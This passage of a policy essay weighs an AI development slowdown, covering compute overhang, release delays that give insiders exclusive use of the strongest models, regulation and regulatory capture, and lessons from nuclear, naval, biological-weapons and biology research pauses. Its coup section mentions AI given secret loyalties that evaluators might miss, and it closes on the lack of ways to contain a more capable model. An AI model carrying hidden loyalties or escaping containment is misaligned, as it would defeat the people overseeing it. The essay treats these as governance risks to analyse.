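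An overhang would most help the developers with the most chips. If every developer reached the same ceiling during the limit, they would be more equal until it ended. A developer with twice as many chips as its nearest rival could then regain its lead in a single training run. Its model could be twice as large, an advantage equal to five or six months of normal growth.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for past examples of such jumps in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. It gave "No" as its short answer to whether a technology that had stalled while its main input kept improving then caught up rapidly.

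AI Impacts found partial exceptions. Land speed records showed some catch-up growth, but it did not last, and few people put much effort into breaking the records. The US Navy's growth between the world wars looked somewhat similar. However, the other great powers' navies did not follow the pattern, and AI Impacts thinks that a navy's total tonnage depends mostly on the international situation rather than on shipbuilding technology.

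A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI may differ from the many technologies in which progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself and stops when that research stops. Progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. This is a good objection, because few technologies have had an input that grew several-fold a year while a ban kept people from using it. The historical search is a reason to doubt that an overhang is inevitable, but it is weak evidence of how large one would be in AI.

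Governments could reduce the jump by lifting a limit in stages. Suppose that when a year-long cap on training compute ends, developers have four times as much computing power available as the cap allowed, and that amount keeps growing fourfold a year. A cap that doubled every three months would catch up after another year, with no single step larger than twofold. But training compute would grow sixteenfold during that year, so developers would still advance faster than they had before the limit.

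A more gradual schedule would avoid this acceleration but leave chips unused for longer, which would make cheating more tempting. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would also rise in stages, with each increase depending on safeguards rather than a date. Testers could then examine models at each stage. But if a safety problem took years to solve, the overhang would keep growing.

### Exclusive use of unreleased models

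A few people could gain too much power during a slowdown even if every participant kept its promises. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a country. They are most concerned about AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. An AI workforce that obeyed only one leader would remove this obstacle. *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report, also warns that someone could give AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. According to the summary, leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage a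 coup, and this could happen even in established democracies.

Davidson and his co-authors distinguish between concentration across AI projects and concentration inside the leading ones, and a slowdown can affect the two differently. A capability ceiling that limits all developers lets the slower ones catch up, so no project has abilities that the others lack. Delaying release keeps the strongest models inside their developers, where executives and some staff can use abilities that customers, journalists and most of the government cannot.

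There may be excellent reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public, but doing so makes anyone who still has access to it relatively more powerful. This is already happening to some extent. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. According to Axios, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

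Of the main limits a slowdown could impose, release delays are the least likely to let China overtake the United States, because Chinese developers cannot copy models they never see. But delays also keep those models from almost everyone in the United States, which concentrates power among the few people who can use them. A limit on internal use would reduce this concentration of power but shrink the US lead more.

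In slides published by the World Bank, Arvind Narayanan argues that trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading makes shocks much more sudden when they occur. If only the developer can use a model for a year and it then leaks, defenders will have had no practice against it. But releasing a model early could give criminals access before defenders are ready. Giving selected defenders access first is a compromise, but it requires someone to choose them.

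Embedded evaluators could make a coup harder to prepare if they had the right to see who used internal models and for what. That right would go beyond the safety checks that Amodei proposes. Even then, evaluators might not notice a secret loyalty, and they would need someone outside the company who could act on their reports. Keeping several developers at a similar level would also help, since none could then be sure of overpowering the others.

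A slowdown could also strengthen one country. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from global AI governance. The newspaper speaks for a government that wants better chips, but Amodei does say he wants to keep democracies' lead as large as possible. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to see a US slowdown combined with tighter export controls as an attempt to fix the result of the race rather than as restraint.

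### Regulators and the companies they regulate

Sacks thinks a legally enforced slowdown would protect the largest developers. In his September post, he said Anthropic and OpenAI already had a "duopoly" at the frontier and accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in August he had compared a proposed approval body to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for tests while China went ahead.

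A queue for model reviews could determine which company leads. If two developers are three months apart and an agency takes four months to review each model, one at a time, the order in which it accepts their applications matters more than the three-month gap. The agency could avoid this by reviewing models at the same time and publishing deadlines.

Rules can also protect large companies through compliance costs. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, their obligations would include publishing a risk report at least every six months, reporting serious incidents within 15 days and hiring an independent evaluator. The framework's narrow scope answers much of the objection that small companies could not afford to comply.

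The framework's thresholds would not fully protect newcomers, because a growing company would become subject to the rules at about the time it began to compete with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a large developer might spend $25 million on safety testing. That is 5% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year from AI, one of the thresholds, but only 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. Even 5% is unlikely to keep out a company that can raise billions for chips. A long wait for approval could more easily keep it out, since it would have to pay for its data centres while earning nothing from the new model.

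Exempting small models also carries risk. According to the Axios report, safety advocates point out that people can download some of these models and customise them in ways that leave few guardrails. Regulating them would burden far more businesses, so a government has to accept some risk from small models or place more of the burden on newcomers.

The effects of the rules matter more than the companies' motives. In 2025, when Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, Albergotti replied that Amodei and his colleagues were not faking their concern. But sincere people can still propose rules that favor their own company. The concentration Sacks describes arose without any slowdown, so regulation did not cause it, though bad regulation could make it permanent.

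Sacks also fears the government itself. In November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department that would have to approve every frontier model. He expected it to suppress opinions it disliked and produce "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of his charge that companies would capture the regulator. A small, transparent agency with narrow duties would threaten free speech less, but rich companies might influence it more easily.

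Some proposals would concentrate a lot of authority. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants a cabinet-level agency that could "inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause or command a shutdown". A bipartisan House bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to suspend or shut down an AI product. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models but would let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Court review would make political abuse harder, and so would limiting the agency to judging specified dangers such as biological weapons.

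The government has considerable power even without these laws. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could not check its users' citizenship and had to block everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no details of the government's concerns. Sacks defended the administration the next day. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrict officials more than they were then, so opposing a new agency does not by itself protect developers from arbitrary decisions.

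### When a race would concentrate more power

An unrestrained race can also produce a sudden winner. In the self-improvement example above, an eight-month lead grows to about 18.5 months' worth of progress after a year. If both developers move at half speed, it grows to only about 11 months' worth. If they face the same capability ceiling, the follower can catch up completely.

The winner of a race could also keep its best models to itself. A developer with a model that greatly speeds up research has a commercial reason to use it internally before selling it to competitors. The developer would not need an agency's permission, and outsiders might not know how far ahead it was. A race therefore protects against exclusive access only if rivals stay close behind or the law requires disclosure.

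Which path leads to more inequality depends mainly on how fast advantages grow and who is bound by the limits:

| Circumstances | More unequal path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is steady, copying is easy and approval is expensive | Slowdown | Rivals would have stayed close without it, while the rules keep newcomers out |
| Self-improvement is strong, copying is hard and a common ceiling binds every major developer | Race | The leader pulls away in a race, but followers catch up under the ceiling |
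| Self-improvement is strong and a capable rival stays outside the agreement | Slowdown, if the leaders move more slowly than the rival for long enough | The rival overtakes them and then pulls away |
| Limits apply to release but not to internal use | Slowdown, unless the leader would have kept its models private anyway | A few insiders have exclusive use of the strongest models |
| Limits end all at once and one developer has far more chips | Slowdown, if rivals would otherwise have stayed close | The developer with the most chips can make the largest jump |

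The third case is the hardest for the United States, because self-improvement makes both racing and slowing down riskier. If US developers race, one of them may gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including its own government. If they slow down too much without China, a Chinese developer may gain that advantage instead. An intermediate speed would let them keep their lead over China while the leading US company gains less on its domestic rivals, but only if Chinese developers are slower than US developers running at full speed and the US companies all accept the same limit. Better security and chip controls would reduce v and so allow a deeper slowdown, though a Chinese government that expected to stay behind permanently would have more reason to sabotage US projects or speed up its own.

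## Earlier moratoria and arms limits

The closest precedent for two hostile states pausing AI development is the nuclear testing moratorium, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. In 1961, President John F. Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing in secret during the pause and surging ahead when it ended. Governments have also limited battleships and biological weapons by treaty, and biologists have twice voluntarily paused risky research.

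### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The moratorium stopped nuclear explosions but left all sides free to design and build weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout had caused worldwide alarm, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. Scientists from both sides then met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same.

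The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing was voluntary, with no signed agreement. The weapons scientist John Foster wrote in his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium. Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Four days later, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the United States was no longer obliged to suspend tests but would do so for the time being. In December 1959, he declared in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country would be free to resume testing from the new year, and promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

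In his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union "callously broke its moratorium". By 1961, however, there was no formal agreement in place. Khrushchev did treat the moratorium as real, warning in 1960 that any country that broke it would force the others to follow.

Nobody built the 170 posts either, so each side relied on its own instruments and spies. In July 1961, a panel of scientists told Kennedy that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* says that US intelligence had noticed suspicious activity that could equally have had other explanations. Foster later wrote that neither country had tested between November 1958 and September 1961, so the moratorium held for 34 months without effective checks.

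Negotiators came close to replacing the nuclear testing moratorium with a treaty in the spring of 1960. They had agreed to ban all but small underground tests and to suspend those for a time, but they had not settled how many inspections to allow or how long the suspension would last. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

On 10 July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn, according to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). He was in a crisis with the West over Berlin, had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and wanted to look tough. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. By Foster's count, it carried out 45 tests in 65 days. The largest bomb, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons, more than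 3,300 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans easily detected it but overestimated its size, with Kennedy giving 58 megatons and Foster 63.

### Whether the Soviet Union gained by preparing

When the moratorium ended, the Soviet Union was ready to test on a large scale, but the United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. The Americans resumed small underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. During the Soviet series, Foster estimated that tests of that number and size needed about a year of preparation, according to a document in an online archive of the human-rights group ICAAD. Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists agreed.

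The Soviet Union learned a lot from the tests. A US panel under the physicist Hans Bethe analysed the debris and concluded in a draft summary from November 1961, also in the ICAAD archive, that some designs had no American counterpart. In weight classes down to 1,000 pounds, Soviet bombs were as powerful for their weight as anything the United States could build from its 1958 tests. Stanislaw Ulam, who helped invent the American hydrogen bomb, apparently thought the Soviets had closed the gap in weapon design (this document is also in the ICAAD archive).

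But the advantage was limited. Kennedy told Americans that the tests "in and by themselves" had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but he worried more about what the Soviets might learn from a second series if the United States made no progress of its own. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), newly tested designs were very unlikely to become usable weapons within a few months. Bethe, Foster and colleagues wrote in their final report that the Soviets would need more tests to match US technology for the lightest weapons.

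According to Wellerstein's history, Soviet designers built the 50-megaton bomb in about four months, after the July meeting. They used a casing left over from a bomb abandoned in the 1950s and a design principle tested in February 1958. The most famous test of the series therefore owed little to preparations during the moratorium. The other tests are better evidence of secret preparation, because nobody could have prepared dozens of different devices from scratch in seven weeks.

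Both countries had continued to develop weapons during the moratorium, as Eisenhower had openly said the United States would, so each had an overhang of untested designs. Foster thought the United States could soon test the designs it had prepared, but would learn little from them. The Soviet Union gained a head start of some months because it could test its designs first.

The moratorium seems to have postponed tests more than it prevented them. The 231 atmospheric tests of 1953–58 average about 39 a year. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which averages more than 50 a year over 1959–62, even though the moratorium covered nearly three of those four years. The comparison is rough, because the second figure includes underground tests and the Berlin crisis gave both sides another reason to test. Still, this is a clearer case of catch-up than AI Impacts found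 in its search for overhangs, though the number of tests does not measure the quality of the weapons.

The scientists who advised Kennedy in July 1961 had explained why the Soviet Union might want to end the moratorium. If neither side tested, the United States would keep its technological lead for some time, but if both tested, they would probably reach the same general level. A Chinese government that believed its developers were behind would have a similar reason to leave an AI moratorium.

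### Who wanted to test again

Foster and Ogle both spent their careers in the US weapons programme, and their account is partly an argument for staying ready to test. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, the historian Richard Moore questions whether resuming tests was technically necessary, at least for Britain. He finds that ministers were very reluctant and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests. In his account, the real reason for the tests was to support the United States, though it was convenient to describe them as technically necessary.

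The Pentagon pushed for new tests throughout the moratorium, but Kennedy's advisers told him in July that no proposed test was so urgent that a reasonable delay would be critical. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev that more tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Politicians may therefore end a pause even when their own experts see little to gain from ending it.

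The Soviet series also revived American interest in enormous bombs. The White House publicly dismissed the 50-megaton test as a political act, but Wellerstein found that US weapons laboratories were already estimating what a 100-megaton bomb would require. One group wanted to reconsider weapons of up to 1,000 megatons.

### From an informal pause to a treaty

Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another state broke an agreement. Time reported that US officials now wanted inspectors to look for test preparations as well as explosions.

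The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The United States first asked for 20 a year and later treated eight to ten as enough, while Khrushchev would accept two or three at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A rival therefore cannot tell whether a state is refusing inspections because it is cheating or because it is behind.

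On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from outside. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Cuban missile crisis had increased interest in a deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar effect after the Second World War, when the shock of the atomic bomb briefly made radical proposals for arms control politically possible, although the proposals failed.

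The treaty was binding, and it worked well against fallout. It also blocked the development of very large bombs, which would have needed atmospheric tests. It did much less to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years, and China saw the negotiations as directed against it. Some underground tests also released radioactive gas that crossed borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013), but the superpowers avoided publicly criticising each other over possible breaches.

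### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. They signed a binding treaty with France and Italy that limited the total weight of each country's battleships and, with a few exceptions, banned building new ones for ten years. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, but US codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would accept 60%.

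The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and the treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. MIRI's draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites this list as a precedent. Countries could hide a ship's weight more easily than the number of ships they had. In 1936, the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs in Gibraltar, where British dockyard staff found that it was well over the weight limit for its class.

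After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, navies soon shifted their spending to ships that the treaty restricted less. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the five signatories began a cruiser race, which a second treaty tried to contain in 1930. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which became more important than battleships in the Pacific war. A cap on training compute would likewise invite frontier developers to shift their spending to whatever the cap restricted less.

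Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty. Its designers had already begun planning the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Japan laid down the ship in 1937, hid its true size, and completed it in December 1941. Two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond because battleships took years to build.

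The Washington Naval Treaty saved all five signatories money at first. Japan also avoided a race against a much larger economy, and became safer because the treaty banned new US and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Historians disagree about the longer-term effects. Robert Gordon Kaufman has argued that the naval treaties left the democracies weaker against Japan, though his criticism is partly of American policy, because for years the United States built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. Emily Goldman has argued that the Washington agreement worked while it was tied to a wider political settlement in the Pacific.

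### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It is binding but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the treaty required it to give up very little.

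The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

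This history weakens the hope that whistleblowers will expose a secret AI project. Suppose that only 1,000 people understood the programme's real purpose, and that Pasechnik was the first to reveal its scale, 14 years after the convention took effect. That is one disclosure in 168,000 person-months, or a monthly chance of about 0.0006% per person. The earlier whistleblowing example assumed 0.2%, more than 300 times as high. Staff at a US company can speak far more safely than Soviet scientists could, but the gap between the two rates shows how unreliable whistleblowing could be in an authoritarian state.

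The Soviet Union does not seem to have gained much from secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Its weapons could not deter states that did not know about them, and Biopreparat spent heavily on weapons of doubtful military use. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that neither side could correct without inspections.

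Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have complied with it, and it made biological weapons less respectable, so people go too far when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that a treaty without verification is worthless. But it failed to restrain the state that most wanted to cheat. Governments later negotiated an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its drug companies' trade secrets. AI developers also object to inspectors because they fear for their trade secrets.

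### Pauses by biologists

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer-causing viruses might escape from a laboratory. The pause was voluntary, and nobody inspected laboratories to check compliance. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the danger. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than expected.

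*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the usual account, in which the measures worked and everyone observed the moratorium. Scientists had good reason to comply, because a breakthrough was worth little to them unless they published it, and publication would expose a breach. But researchers did not always follow the later rules. In 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA before the authorities had approved it.

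Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, who have both written histories of the controversy, are more critical of Asilomar. They argue that the scientists treated the problem mainly as one of laboratory safety, which kept decisions largely in their own hands. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, a serious omission because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

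The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gained public trust and mostly kept control of their field. The pause also came before there was an industry to resist it, and would have been much harder to arrange a few years later. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed Paul Berg's letter calling for the pause. That November, Stanford University filed a patent application naming them as inventors, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

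Flu researchers also began a voluntary pause in January 2012. Two teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, about 40 scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Compliance depended on a small community of researchers whose funders and journals were watching them. Both teams published their results during the pause. The scientists declared it over in January 2013, although those with US funding had to wait for new government rules before resuming.

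The pause gave governments time to write those rules and let the researchers keep their field open, but it did not settle whether the research was worth the risk. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the restriction in December 2017.

### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Parties | Commercial stakes | Visibility of cheating | Speed of advantage | Result |
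|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Three states | Low | High for tests in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests and preparations | Months for a head start, years for superiority | Collapsed after 34 months; a partial treaty followed |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Five states | Moderate: shipyards lost orders, but governments saved money | High for battleships, lower for their weight | Years | Limited battleships until Japan left |
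| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 190 states today | Low for weapons, high for ordinary biotechnology | Very low | Probably years | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientists in several countries | Low, but about to rise | Low until publication | Months, for whoever published first | Led to safety rules |
| H5N1 pause | About 40 scientists | Low | Low until publication | Months, for whoever published first | Led to rules, but the dispute continued |
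| Frontier AI | Several developers under two main governments | Very high | High for large data centres, low for research | Possibly months | – |

Frontier AI looks like the more successful cases in that it involves few major parties. The three states in the 1963 test ban treaty accounted for nearly all nuclear tests, and a few developers account for most frontier models. But a capable AI developer that stayed outside a slowdown might take the lead, whereas France and China could stay outside the test ban without overtaking anyone.

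The commercial stakes in AI are unlike those in any of the earlier successes. Biologists paused before their field had an industry, and the naval treaty saved governments money. Roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A slowdown would save developers some spending on chips, but investors have already paid for data centres and expect a return on them.

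Violations of limits on AI development would be partly visible. Outsiders can count large data centres but not easily measure their capacity, as with battleships. Research on better training methods is easier to hide, more like biological weapons work. *What if Anthropic is right* calls the comparison with nuclear arms control useful but incomplete, because nuclear explosions left unmistakable signatures. Governments could copy the 1963 treaty by limiting only what they can see, such as the largest training runs. Developers would then shift to work the limits didn't cover, much as nuclear states moved their tests underground, and could still make a lot of progress.

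The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states would defect from an AI moratorium and that nobody could force a powerful one to comply. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years, although nobody could have forced the superpowers to comply. It held partly because each knew that if it tested, the other would follow. That threat was enough as long as a cheater could gain little before its rival responded. Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet Union would need three to four years of extensive secret tests to gain technological superiority. With recursive self-improvement, an AI developer might need only months to gain an advantage, which makes AI more dangerous than even the cases where earlier limits failed.

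A pause would also reduce readiness less in AI than it did in nuclear testing. The United States let its test sites decay during the testing moratorium, and its scientists moved on to other work. AI developers would keep their chips and most of their engineers busy serving customers, so all of them could resume quickly. A country that ended an AI pause might therefore get a shorter head start than the Soviet Union did in 1961, but the others would have less time to respond before that head start mattered.

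The treaties also give little guidance on when a limit has served its purpose and should end. None of the agreements that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines, including the naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, sets conditions for ending the agreement as a whole; they mainly cover how a single state can leave. The recombinant DNA pause is a better model for AI in this respect, because scientists used it to agree on precautions and then resumed their work. But they already knew how to contain bacteria in a laboratory and could weaken them to make survival outside unlikely. AI researchers do not yet have a comparably reliable way to contain a model more capable than they are.
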